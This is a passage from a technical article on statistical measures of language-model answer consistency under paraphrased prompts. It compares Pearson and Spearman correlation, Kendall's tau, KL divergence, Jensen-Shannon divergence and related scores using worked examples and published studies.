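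The top answer contributes 0.8836 to both sums and everything else contributes about 0.001, so the tail (the unlikely options) barely affects r. Huang and colleagues wanted to preserve the teacher's relative ranks, but r guarantees this only when it equals exactly 1. *Robustness-Reinforced Knowledge Distillation with Correlation Distance and Network Pruning* (2023) supplements the correlation of values with a correlation of ranks, which does detect the reversal.

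Another remedy is to correlate the logarithms of the probabilities. For pair 3 this lowers r to 0.90, because going from 0.03 to 0.01 is a threefold change however small the numbers are. Changing the temperature multiplies every log-probability by the same factor and adds a constant, so two distributions that differ only in temperature always have a log correlation of exactly 1. At temperature 2, (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) becomes (0.48, 0.26, 0.14, 0.12). The ordinary correlation between these is still 0.99, so neither version measures confidence. It is slightly below 1 because changing the temperature isn't the same as mixing with the uniform distribution, which would leave the ordinary correlation at exactly 1.

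One very unlikely option can dominate log correlation, which is a serious weakness. Suppose that paraphrasing a question changes the model's probabilities from (0.60, 0.30, 0.099, 0.001) to (0.30, 0.60, 0.099, 0.001). The model's top answer has changed, and ordinary r is 0.57, but log correlation is 0.98 because the last option is extremely unlikely under both wordings. Log correlation is also undefined if any probability is zero, which often happens when researchers estimate probabilities by counting sampled answers. For multiple-choice questions with implausible options, it is probably a worse default than ordinary r.

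Computing r on log-probabilities connects it to KL divergence. Log-probabilities differ from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, only by a constant that doesn't affect correlation. *PKD* (2022), a distillation method for object detectors, standardises two sets of scores to the same mean and spread before converting them into probabilities. At very high temperatures, minimising the KL divergence between those probabilities is equivalent to maximising the Pearson correlation of the original scores. *Adaptive Temperature Based on Logits Correlation in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) derives a similar approximation. The equivalence depends on standardising, which removes differences in scale. Answer distributions taken directly from a model keep those differences, so r and KL divergence can give very different results.

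### Association and agreement

Medical statisticians have long objected to using r as a measure of agreement. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Their readings for 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, but the meters could differ by almost 80 litres per minute, too much for a doctor to use them interchangeably. Altman and Bland later reported in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* that the paper had more than 27,000 citations.

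Their central point is that r equals 1 whenever the readings lie on a rising straight line, whereas agreement requires them to lie on the line where the two readings are equal. Readings can lie on a different line if one instrument reads higher by a constant amount or a constant factor. They illustrate a change of scale with calipers that pinch a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. Plotting the full reading against half the reading gives a perfect correlation, although one number is always twice the other.

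This objection applies only in part to answer distributions. Both vectors have a mean of 1/K, so one can't be higher than the other by a constant amount. If r is 1, the points lie on a line through (1/K, 1/K), and the vectors can differ only if its slope isn't 1. For example, halving the spread of (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) gives (0.325, 0.275, 0.225, 0.175), and r between the two is still 1, as with the calipers. A change in slope is a change in confidence, so r misses what many studies of paraphrase set out to measure.

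Bland and Altman also noted that correlation depends on the range of the data. The meters had a correlation of 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above, both lower than the overall 0.94. It would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than across everyone. For answer distributions, the range corresponds to confidence, and the effect is much larger. In pair 1, the four probabilities change by −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, and r is −1. The same changes turn (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) into (0.88, 0.01, 0.04, 0.07), and r is 0.997. A model that becomes more confident can therefore gain a higher mean r even if its probabilities move just as much as before.

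Bland and Altman recommended looking at the differences themselves, summarised by their mean and standard deviation. The mean difference between two answer distributions is always zero, but the standard deviation is informative:

| Pair | r | Standard deviation of qᵢ − pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1: near-uniform, order reversed | −1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2: confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 3: same top answer, tail reversed | 0.999 | 0.02 |
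| 4: confident answer flips | −0.30 | 0.74 |

Pair 1 is the least consistent of the four pairs when ranked by correlation, but the second most consistent when ranked by the size of the differences. Pair 2 changed more than seven times as much as pair 1. Lin's concordance coefficient, a modified correlation that falls when the scales differ, would correct the perfect score in the calipers example, but it would still give pair 1 a value of −1 because its two vectors have the same spread.

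## Spearman correlation of the order of preference

The unlikely options barely affect Pearson correlation because their probabilities are small. Spearman correlation, written ρ, gives them more influence by replacing each probability with its rank, from 1 for the most probable option to K for the least. It is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks.

### The rank formula

If no two options are equally probable, the ranks under both wordings are the whole numbers from 1 to K. Their mean and variance are therefore fixed, and Pearson's formula simplifies to

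$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of option i. With four options this is 1 − Σdᵢ²/10. Suppose one wording of the atmosphere question gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) and another gives (0.50, 0.10, 0.25, 0.15). The ranks are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 2, 3), the squared differences are 0, 4, 1 and 1, and ρ = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

The squared differences always add up to an even number, from 0 for identical orders to 20 for a complete reversal. So ρ can take only eleven values on a four-option question, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Four options can come in 24 orders, and comparing each of them with a fixed first order gives these counts:

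| ρ | Orders | Orders with the same top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 or less | 13 | 0 |

With four items, a random order matches the first one exactly with probability 1/24, or 4.2%, and scores at least 0.8 with probability 1/6. So only ρ = 1 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and no result is significant at 2.5% (University of York, *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient*).

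The table also shows that a higher ρ doesn't mean a more stable answer. The answer always changes when ρ is 0.6, but it may stay the same when ρ is 0.2.

### Ties

Recorded probabilities often tie, even though a model's exact probabilities are rarely equal. An option with a probability of 0.01 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 sampled replies, and all options that don't appear tie at zero. Rounding small probabilities also creates ties.

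Tied options usually get the average of the ranks they occupy. If the 20 replies split 14, 4, 1 and 1, the ranks are 1, 2, 3.5 and 3.5. With ties, the short formula is no longer valid, and the Spearman correlation has to be computed as the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For example, if all 20 replies are nitrogen under one wording and all 20 are oxygen under the other, the ranks are (1, 3, 3, 3) and (3, 1, 3, 3). Their Pearson correlation is −1/3, while the short formula gives 0.2.

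Ties can change ρ greatly when a model is confident. In pair 3, the top answer stays at 0.94 and the other three options reverse order, so ρ is 0.2. In pair 4, the 0.94 moves to another option, and ρ is 0.8. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place turns every 0.94 into 0.9 and ties the other three options at 0, which changes ρ to 1 for pair 3 and −1/3 for pair 4. When the other options are all at 0, ρ equals r and depends only on whether the top answers agree. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different values of ρ if one read exact probabilities and the other counted replies.

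*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of a tie. The items may really share a rank, or they may have an order that the data don't reveal. Zeros in a sample of replies are the second kind. When the order is unknown, one can average the correlation over every way of breaking the ties. Two identical vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) then score 0.6, because the three zeros in each could be in any order. The usual method, which gives tied items the average of their ranks, gives the two vectors a score of 1.

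Code that simply sorts the options may break ties by position, which is a mistake. Suppose that (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and that the code puts tied options in alphabetical order. The last two options then get the same ranks in both distributions, and ρ rises from −1/3 to 0.8. Corsi and Urbano found the same kind of inflation in search results when they broke ties by document ID.

Heavy ties also occur when ρ compares scores across many items. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma3 27B graded 2,780 research articles from one to four stars, and ρ measured agreement with one researcher's grades. Prompts that led to whole-number grades produced only two or three distinct values per run. In one run, 2,643 articles got three stars, so about 90% of all pairs of articles were tied. Prompts that allowed any value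 in between produced 14 to 18 distinct grades, and prompts allowing fractions tended to give a higher ρ. Among prompts with equivalent meaning, ρ still ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 after averaging ten runs per article.

### Preference without confidence

ρ depends only on the order of the options, and changing the temperature does not change that order. At temperature 0.1, the distribution (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) becomes roughly (0.946, 0.053, 0.001, 0.000001). Between these two distributions, r is 0.80 and ρ is exactly 1. Mixing with the uniform distribution also preserves the order, and in that case both ρ and r are 1.

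This makes ρ useful for separating preference from confidence. In pair 2, confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.97, but the model still prefers the options in the same order, so ρ is 1. The change in confidence lowers r to 0.78, although r doesn't measure that change properly. Reporting ρ alongside a separate measure of confidence shows whether a paraphrase has changed the order of preference or the confidence.

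Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, measured order and strength separately. They took 75 pairs of words, such as "men" and "women", in eight languages and compared how strongly six models preferred one order ("men and women") with how common that order was in web text. They ranked the phrases by the probability of a given order and calculated ρ across phrases, because each phrase has only two possible orders and ρ for a single phrase would be 1 or −1.

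Gemma-3-12B ranked the phrases better than Llama-3.2-3B, with an average ρ of 0.541 against 0.505, but its probabilities were further from the web frequencies, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.113 against 0.102. It also chose the more common order less often, in 73.1% of cases against 74.8%. These gaps are small, but they show that the measures can rank models differently. A model could even rank all the phrases perfectly and still put many probabilities on the wrong side of 0.5, because ρ depends only on the order of the probabilities.

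Spearman correlation also ignores the size of differences, so a tiny difference can affect it as much as a large one. In pair 1, only 0.08 of the probability moves, but ρ is −1, the lowest possible score. If a model is close to guessing, its ranks may be mostly noise.

### Two blind spots

The values for pairs 3 and 4 are the reverse of what most readers would expect from a measure of consistency. In pair 4, the model is 94% confident in one answer under the first wording and 94% confident in a different one under the second. But the new top answer was previously in second place, so only two neighbouring ranks have changed places:

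$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1^2 + 1^2 + 0 + 0}{10} = 0.8$$

The result would be the same if the third and fourth options had swapped. In pair 3, the answer and its probability are unchanged, and the options with 0.03 and 0.01 trade places:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{0 + 2^2 + 0 + 2^2}{10} = 0.2$$

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A model that never changes its top answer but orders the other three at random would have a mean ρ of 0.6. A model that swaps its top two options between paraphrases of every question, leaving the rest in place, would have a higher mean of 0.8, even though its top answer changes every time.

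For K options, the mean ρ for the model with a fixed top answer and a random tail is 3/(K + 1). With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, this is only 0.27, while swapping only the top two options gives 0.99. A low ρ on a factual benchmark may therefore indicate only that the model has no stable preference among wrong answers, which hardly matters to users.

### Why longer lists are more informative

Like Pearson's r, Spearman's coefficient has a standard deviation of 1/√(K − 1) when the answers are unrelated. This is 0.58 for four options, 0.27 for a ranking of 15 countries and 0.06 for 300 possible outcomes. The coefficient can also take more values when there are more items. *A126972* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists 21 possible values for five items, 166 for ten and 561 for fifteen. A table from the University of Washington gives 0.525 as the two-sided 5% threshold for 15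 items. With five items, only 1 and −1 are significant at that level, because just two of the 120 possible orders (1.7%) give either value.

Spearman's ρ counts the middle and bottom of a ranking as much as the top. This is reasonable when the list ranks countries or outcomes by how much a model values them, because the whole order is part of the preference under study. It is less suitable for most multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer and several wrong ones whose order is of little interest. Longer lists reduce the noise in ρ but don't make it more sensitive to the top answer.

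### Kendall's tau and top-weighted measures

Kendall's τ compares the options two at a time. If C pairs of options have the same order under both wordings and D pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is easier to interpret than a sum of squared rank differences, because a τ of 0.8 means that 10% of the pairs of options have reversed order. But τ has the same limitations as Spearman correlation. Four options make six pairs. One of them reverses in question pair 4, which gives a τ of 0.67, and three reverse in question pair 3, which gives a τ of 0.

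Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, describes this problem on a far larger scale. He ranks about four million Wikipedia pages by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, a score that also accounts for where the links come from. The two rankings have similar top pages, but Kendall's τ is only 0.75 overall and 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links. Vigna therefore weights each pair of items by the sum of 1/rank for its two members, which raises the overall figure to 0.95.

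Other measures replace the ranks with scores that are further apart near the top. Savage scores give the option in place i the sum 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/K, so four options score 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several such measures, including one by Maturi and Abdelfattah that uses wⁱ as the score, for some w between 0 and 1. Both methods then calculate the Pearson correlation of the scores.

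Rank-biased overlap, which Corsi and Urbano extended to handle ties, works differently. It finds the share of options that two lists have in common among their first one, first two, first three and so on, then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor called the persistence. A low persistence puts most of the weight on the top. For pairs 3 and 4, these measures give:

| Measure | Pair 3: same answer, tail reversed | Pair 4: confident answer flips |
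|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Vigna's weighted τ | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of Savage scores | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of wⁱ, w = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Rank-biased overlap, persistence 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

With Vigna's weights the gap is narrower, but the flipped answer still scores as more consistent. Vigna designed them for lists of millions of items, where steeper weights would make everything below the top irrelevant, and accepts that steeper weights may suit very short lists. The last three measures put the pairs in the expected order. Rank-biased overlap is harder to interpret because it is never negative and two rankings of the same four options always overlap completely by the fourth place, so even a full reversal scores 0.21 at this persistence.

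No choice of weights restores the information about size. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, so reporting ρ with the rate of answer flips is probably simpler.

### Ranking models instead of answers

Rank statistics have an older use in research on paraphrases, which is easy to confuse with comparing answer distributions. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions for tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, then ranked models by their accuracy under each wording. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which treats m wordings as judges ranking n models. Let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives. Without ties, these sums average m(n + 1)/2, and W compares their squared deviations from that average with the total they would reach if every wording agreed:

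$$W = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i - \tfrac{m(n+1)}{2}\right)^2}{m^2\, n(n^2-1)/12}$$

Kendall's W is 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. If there are no ties, the mean Spearman correlation ρ over all pairs of wordings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of wordings, so W and mean ρ are nearly equal when there are many wordings. W was 0.271 for the missing-letter task and 0.913 for a logical deduction task. On another task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models with one wording and ninth with another.

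Mizrahi and colleagues also reported that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of wordings with a negative τ. This is less striking given that a typical task had at least 175 wordings, and so more than 15,000 pairs. Each accuracy was also measured on 100 examples, so its standard error was up to 5 percentage points, which is enough to reorder models of similar ability by chance. Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased the questions and used many more of them, and found much more stable rankings, with τ above 0.9.

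Neither result measures how consistently a single model ranks its answer options. If a new wording lowered every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, W would still be 1, although every model would have changed many of its answers. W could also be low simply because the models are about equally accurate.

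## KL divergence and its bounded relatives

Neither correlation reliably shows how much a model's confidence has changed. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence responds to any change in the probabilities, because it compares the two values for each option directly:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

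### Expected surprise

In information theory, the surprise of an outcome with probability qᵢ is −ln qᵢ. An outcome that is certain has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.61. If answers follow the distribution p but someone expects them to follow q, their average surprise is −Σpᵢ ln qᵢ. If they expected p, their average surprise would be the entropy of p. KL divergence is the difference between these two averages, the extra surprise from expecting the wrong distribution.

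In pair 2, p is (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and q is (0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.003). Answers from p have an average surprise of 1.28 nats for someone who expects p and 2.76 for someone who expects q. The difference is the sum of one term per option:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = -0.354 + 0.812 + 0.670 + 0.351 = 1.48$$

The KL divergence D = −Σpᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is never negative, although individual terms can be. This is because ln x is never greater than x − 1, so Σpᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is 0.

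### Two directions

Swapping p and q in pair 2 gives D(q‖p) = 0.77 nats, about half as much. The answers now come from q, so 97% of them are the top option. That option has a probability of 0.40 under p, so these answers are only mildly surprising. In the original direction, 60% of the answers are options that have a combined probability of 0.03 under q. KL divergence is large when the first distribution often produces answers that are nearly impossible under the second.

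Some studies have a natural reference distribution. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five models to fill in "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." They then added a sentence in front whose pronoun referred to the customer and so gave no information about the mechanic. The reference is the distribution of answers without the extra sentence, and they calculated D(with‖without) for each item. This direction fits the idea of surprise because it describes someone who expects the usual answers and gets the altered ones. In four of the five models, the sentences with a pronoun caused larger divergences than unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue."

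Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, also used a reference, the original version of each prompt, but they put it first and calculated D(original‖modified). The two papers' values would therefore not be comparable even if both had used the same models and questions.

Two paraphrases usually have no natural order, so the choice of which to put first is arbitrary. Averaging the KL divergence over both directions removes the asymmetry and gives 1.13 nats for pair 2, but the average still has no upper limit.

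### Zeros and smoothing

If an option has some probability under p and none under q, the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is infinite and so is D(p‖q). Sampled answers often produce such zeros. Suppose 20 replies to one wording split 14, 4, 1 and 1 among the four gases, and 20 replies to another split 14, 4, 2 and 0. Only one reply has moved, from carbon dioxide to argon, but the KL divergence from the first wording to the second is infinite.

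The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count before calculating the probabilities. The result depends heavily on the constant:

| Constant added to each count | D(p‖q) in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.66 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.12 |

The largest value is 47 times the smallest, though the data are the same in every row. A very small constant produces the most extreme results, even though it barely changes the probabilities. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ just to stop the software from failing therefore also affects how much a missing answer counts.

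Kumar and colleagues estimated their probabilities from at least 200 answers per setting, and for some sentences a model always chose the same pronoun. If it did so without the extra sentence but not with it, their formula gives infinity, and they don't mention smoothing when they describe the calculation. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 made zeros more likely. With two options, that temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so a pronoun with a probability of 0.05 ends up at 0.0028. Its chance of never appearing in 200 answers rises from almost zero to 58%.

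A study that reports KL divergence should therefore state the direction, the base of the logarithm and the smoothing. Kumar and colleagues use bits, and dividing a value in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits. Even without any zeros to smooth, a study could report the divergence for pair 2 as 0.77, 1.11, 1.48 or 2.13, depending on the direction and the unit.

### What KL divergence says about answer flips

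A small KL divergence can rule out an answer flip, provided the model clearly preferred one option to begin with. The proof uses *total variation distance* (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

TVD is the amount of probability that has moved, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

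Suppose that the top answer under p is option a, with a lead of at least m over every other option. If option b is on top under q, then q_b is at least as large as q_a. Between the two wordings, a's loss and b's gain must together make up the lead:

$$(p_a - q_a) + (q_b - p_b) \;\geq\; p_a - p_b \;\geq\; m$$

The sum of absolute differences is therefore at least m, and TVD is at least m/2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that KL divergence in nats is at least 2 × TVD², so a flip requires

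$$D(p\,\|\,q) \;\geq\; 2\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{m^2}{2}$$

TVD is the same in both directions, so the bound also holds for D(q‖p).

For a lead of 0.5, the threshold is 0.125 nats. In the atmosphere question at the start, nitrogen led by 0.5 under the first wording, and the divergence to the second was 0.057 nats. This is below the threshold, so nitrogen must still have been the most probable answer. The bound is slightly conservative, because oxygen can't tie with nitrogen until the divergence reaches 0.147 nats. At that minimum, the two share their combined probability equally and the other options' probabilities don't change.

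For a lead of 0.05, the threshold is only 0.00125 nats, so a nearly undecided model can change its answer even when the divergence is close to zero. Pairs 1 and 3 have similar divergences, 0.016 and 0.022, but the answer flips in pair 1, where the lead was 0.02, and couldn't have flipped in pair 3, where the lead was 0.91. The guarantee applies only to individual questions, so a low average divergence over a benchmark doesn't rule out flips on some of them.

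A large KL divergence doesn't imply a flip. Going from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.9999, 0.0001) gives 3.0 nats, although the model keeps its answer and only becomes surer of it. That is almost as much as the 3.1 nats of pair 4, where a model with 94% confidence switches to another answer. Moving the 0.0001 closer to zero would raise the divergence without limit and still not change the answer.

A large enough TVD, however, means that the top answer changed. With K options, the top answer always has a probability of at least 1/K. If two wordings share a top answer, their distributions therefore overlap by at least 1/K, and TVD can't exceed 1 − 1/K. With four options, any TVD above 0.75 means that the two wordings have different top answers.

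### Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both the choice of direction and the problem with zeros. It compares each distribution with their average, p̄ = (p + q)/2:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p\,\|\,\bar p) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The average of p and q gives every option at least half the probability that p or q gives it, so the ratio of either to the average never exceeds 2 and JSD can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For the 20 replies in which one answer moved, JSD is 0.022 without smoothing.

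*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives these reasons for preferring JSD to KL divergence, and adds that JSD stays numerically stable when two distributions barely overlap. The paper measures how a cue about the user's identity changes the next-token distribution over each model's whole vocabulary, which ranges from 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JSD.

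For multiple-choice questions, a divergence can detect a loss of coverage if it includes tokens other than the answer letters. In the earlier example, two wordings had coverage of 0.90 and 0.01 but identical rescaled distributions. Grouping all tokens other than the four letters into a fifth category raises JSD from 0 to 0.50 nats and TVD from 0 to 0.89.

For the four pairs, the measures give (in nats, except for TVD):

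| Pair | D(p‖q) | D(q‖p) | JSD | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: near-uniform, order reversed | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 2: confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.97 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 3: same top answer, tail reversed | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 4: confident answer flips | 3.13 | 3.13 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

All of them rank pair 4 first and pair 2 second, and none gives pair 1 the extreme score it got from the correlations. The order of pairs 1 and 3 depends on the measure. Four times as much probability moves in pair 1 as in pair 3, so its TVD is higher. KL divergence and JSD are slightly higher for pair 3, because they depend on ratios and two of the unlikely options change by a factor of three. A fall from 0.03 to 0.01 adds as much to TVD as a fall from 0.50 to 0.48. That is sensible for measuring how often users will get a different answer, but less so if the unlikely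 answer is dangerous, such as a wrong drug dose.

In nats, JSD is at least TVD²/2 and at most 0.693 × TVD, so two distributions can't be close by one measure and far apart by the other. When the distributions differ only slightly, JSD is about a quarter of the KL divergence, as in pairs 1 and 3.

JSD values also need a unit. Yang and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give pair 2 a score of 0.32 bits instead of 0.22 nats. Some software returns the square root, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.47 for the same pair with natural logarithms.

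Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether models respond to a patient's gender or to any change in wording. Across 919 medical questions, swapping the gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so most of the apparent effect of gender may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. They compared several statistics for distinguishing a targeted edit from a paraphrase, and JSD and KL divergence on individual questions detected effects far better than the flip rate. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, their example of a change that doesn't flip the answer, has a KL divergence of 0.051 nats.

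Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed a relative of KL divergence that needs no reference wording. They take the model's response to each wording and compare its probability under that wording with its probability under every other wording. The score is the average absolute logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, divided by the length of the response in tokens. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the score was 0.11 for paraphrases and 1.11 for changes of prompt template, meaning that the probability per token typically changed by factors of about 1.1 and 3. With open-ended requests, the score was higher for paraphrases (0.25) than for template changes (0.15).

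Because the index uses absolute values, increases and decreases don't cancel out, and small shifts count for more than they do in KL divergence. If the response is always the top answer, pair 1 scores 0.24 on the index, compared with 0.016 for KL divergence. Pair 3 scores exactly 0 because the index excludes every option the model didn't choose.

### More than two wordings

When a question has several wordings, one can average JSD over all pairs of them. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) defines such an average for physics questions that each have four versions. It is a secondary check on the paper's main measure, the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) averages over pairs of prompt templates. It warns that a distribution read at the end of the prompt shows only whether the model "begins to answer the same way", which is enough when the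 answer is a single letter but not when the model reasons before answering.

The generalised JSD instead compares each wording with the average of all of them. Let n wordings have answer distributions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ⁿ⁾ with average p̄. Then

$$\text{GJSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} D\!\left(p^{(w)}\,\|\,\bar p\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{(w)} \ln p_i^{(w)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{(w)} \ln \bar p_i$$

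The first double sum, divided by n, is the average entropy with a minus sign. In the second, ln p̄ᵢ is the same for every wording, so averaging p⁽ʷ⁾ over the wordings turns it into Σp̄ᵢ ln p̄ᵢ, which is minus the entropy of the average. Therefore

$$\text{GJSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} H\!\left(p^{(w)}\right)$$

This is also the *mutual information* between wording and answer. When you pick a wording at random and draw an answer from its distribution, your uncertainty about the answer is H(p̄) if you don't know the wording and the average of the separate entropies if you do. The mutual information is the difference, or how much knowing the wording reduces your uncertainty. It is 0 only if every wording gives the same distribution. Moore and colleagues use a close variant that replaces p̄ with a slightly different central distribution.

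GJSD is at most the smaller of ln n and ln K. If four wordings each give one answer with certainty and split evenly between two options, GJSD is 0.69 nats but the pairwise average is 0.46, because two of the six pairs agree. If all four choose different options, GJSD doubles to 1.39 and the pairwise average reaches its maximum of 0.69. Estimates of either measure from a few sampled replies per wording tend to be too high, because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly.

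Yang and colleagues report a different mutual information, between a model's answers to the original questions and its answers to the modified ones across a whole dataset. A higher value normally means more consistency, whereas higher mutual information between wording and answer means less. However, a model that says yes to everything scores 0 even though it never changes its answer, and a model that reverses every answer gets the maximum score if its answers are evenly split between yes and no. They also report the phi coefficient, the Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no variables, which is negative when answers systematically reverse.

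### Errica and colleagues' sensitivity score

The formula for GJSD clarifies a popular measure of prompt sensitivity from 2024. Errica and colleagues, who classified each text under 30 versions of the instructions, defined *sensitivity* as the entropy of the averaged distribution divided by its maximum, where C is the number of classes:

$$S = \frac{H(\bar p)}{\ln C} = \frac{\text{GJSD} + \text{average entropy}}{\ln C}$$

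Each version contributed a single answer at temperature 0, so the average entropy is 0 and S is GJSD on a scale from 0 to 1. If 29 of 30 versions give the same class in a task with six classes, S is 0.08.

This made the score useful for finding faulty instructions. In TREC, a set of questions to sort by the type of answer they ask for, Llama 3 was most sensitive on questions about dates. "When did the Hindenberg crash?" scored 0.67, and Llama 3 chose the right class for only 17 of the 30 versions. When Errica and colleagues added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, the score fell to 0.08 and Llama 3 classified 29 versions correctly.

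They tested four models, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on five datasets. On CommitmentBank, a three-class task, average sensitivity with a simple prompt was 0.018 for Llama 3 and 0.203 for Mixtral. Adding a detailed description of each class to the prompt reduced Mixtral's sensitivity to 0.013. These models are now old, and they meant the numbers as a demonstration, not a benchmark.

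The score fails on full probability distributions, which the definition allows. A model that gives all four options 0.25 under every wording has an average entropy of ln 4 and a GJSD of 0. It gets the maximum sensitivity of 1, although rewording has no effect on it. A model that always answers the atmosphere question with (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) scores 0.63, nearly as much as the Hindenburg question did before the correction. Errica and colleagues describe a model's uncertainty under a fixed prompt as "orthogonal to sensitivity", but their formula includes any such uncertainty in the score.

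Subtracting the average entropy solves the problem and gives GJSD. GJSD also stays small when two nearly tied answers swap order between wordings. If half the wordings give (0.51, 0.49) and half give (0.49, 0.51), S is 1 at temperature 0, while GJSD computed from the full distributions is 0.0002 nats.

Their second score, *consistency*, compares predictions for two texts of the same class rather than for two wordings. It averages the predictions for each text over the 30 versions and subtracts the TVD between the two averages from 1. On a set of scientific papers classified into seven fields, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.043 and a consistency of 0.479. The wording of the instructions hardly mattered, but the model often put papers from the same field into different classes. Such errors are mostly a matter of accuracy, but a model that assigned every paper to one field would score 1.

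*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* splits the model's score into contributions from combinations of input variables. It finds that small changes to a prompt can make these contributions very unstable even when the output stays the same. This could help explain why a prompt is fragile, but if the answer distribution doesn't change, the model is still consistent in the sense that matters to users.

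### Answers on an ordered scale

All the measures so far treat the options as unordered categories. That suits the four gases, but many surveys offer a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If a model moves all its probability from "agree" to "strongly agree", TVD is 1 and JSD is ln 2, the same as if it had moved to "strongly disagree". *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with those of human experts, applies JSD to such scales. It also uses the chi-square divergence, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ, which ignores order too and becomes infinite when qᵢ is zero and pᵢ isn't.

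*Wasserstein distance* takes the order into account by multiplying the probability that moves by the number of steps it moves, using the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other. For options one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between cumulative probabilities:

$$W(p, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{j=1}^{i} (p_j - q_j) \right|$$

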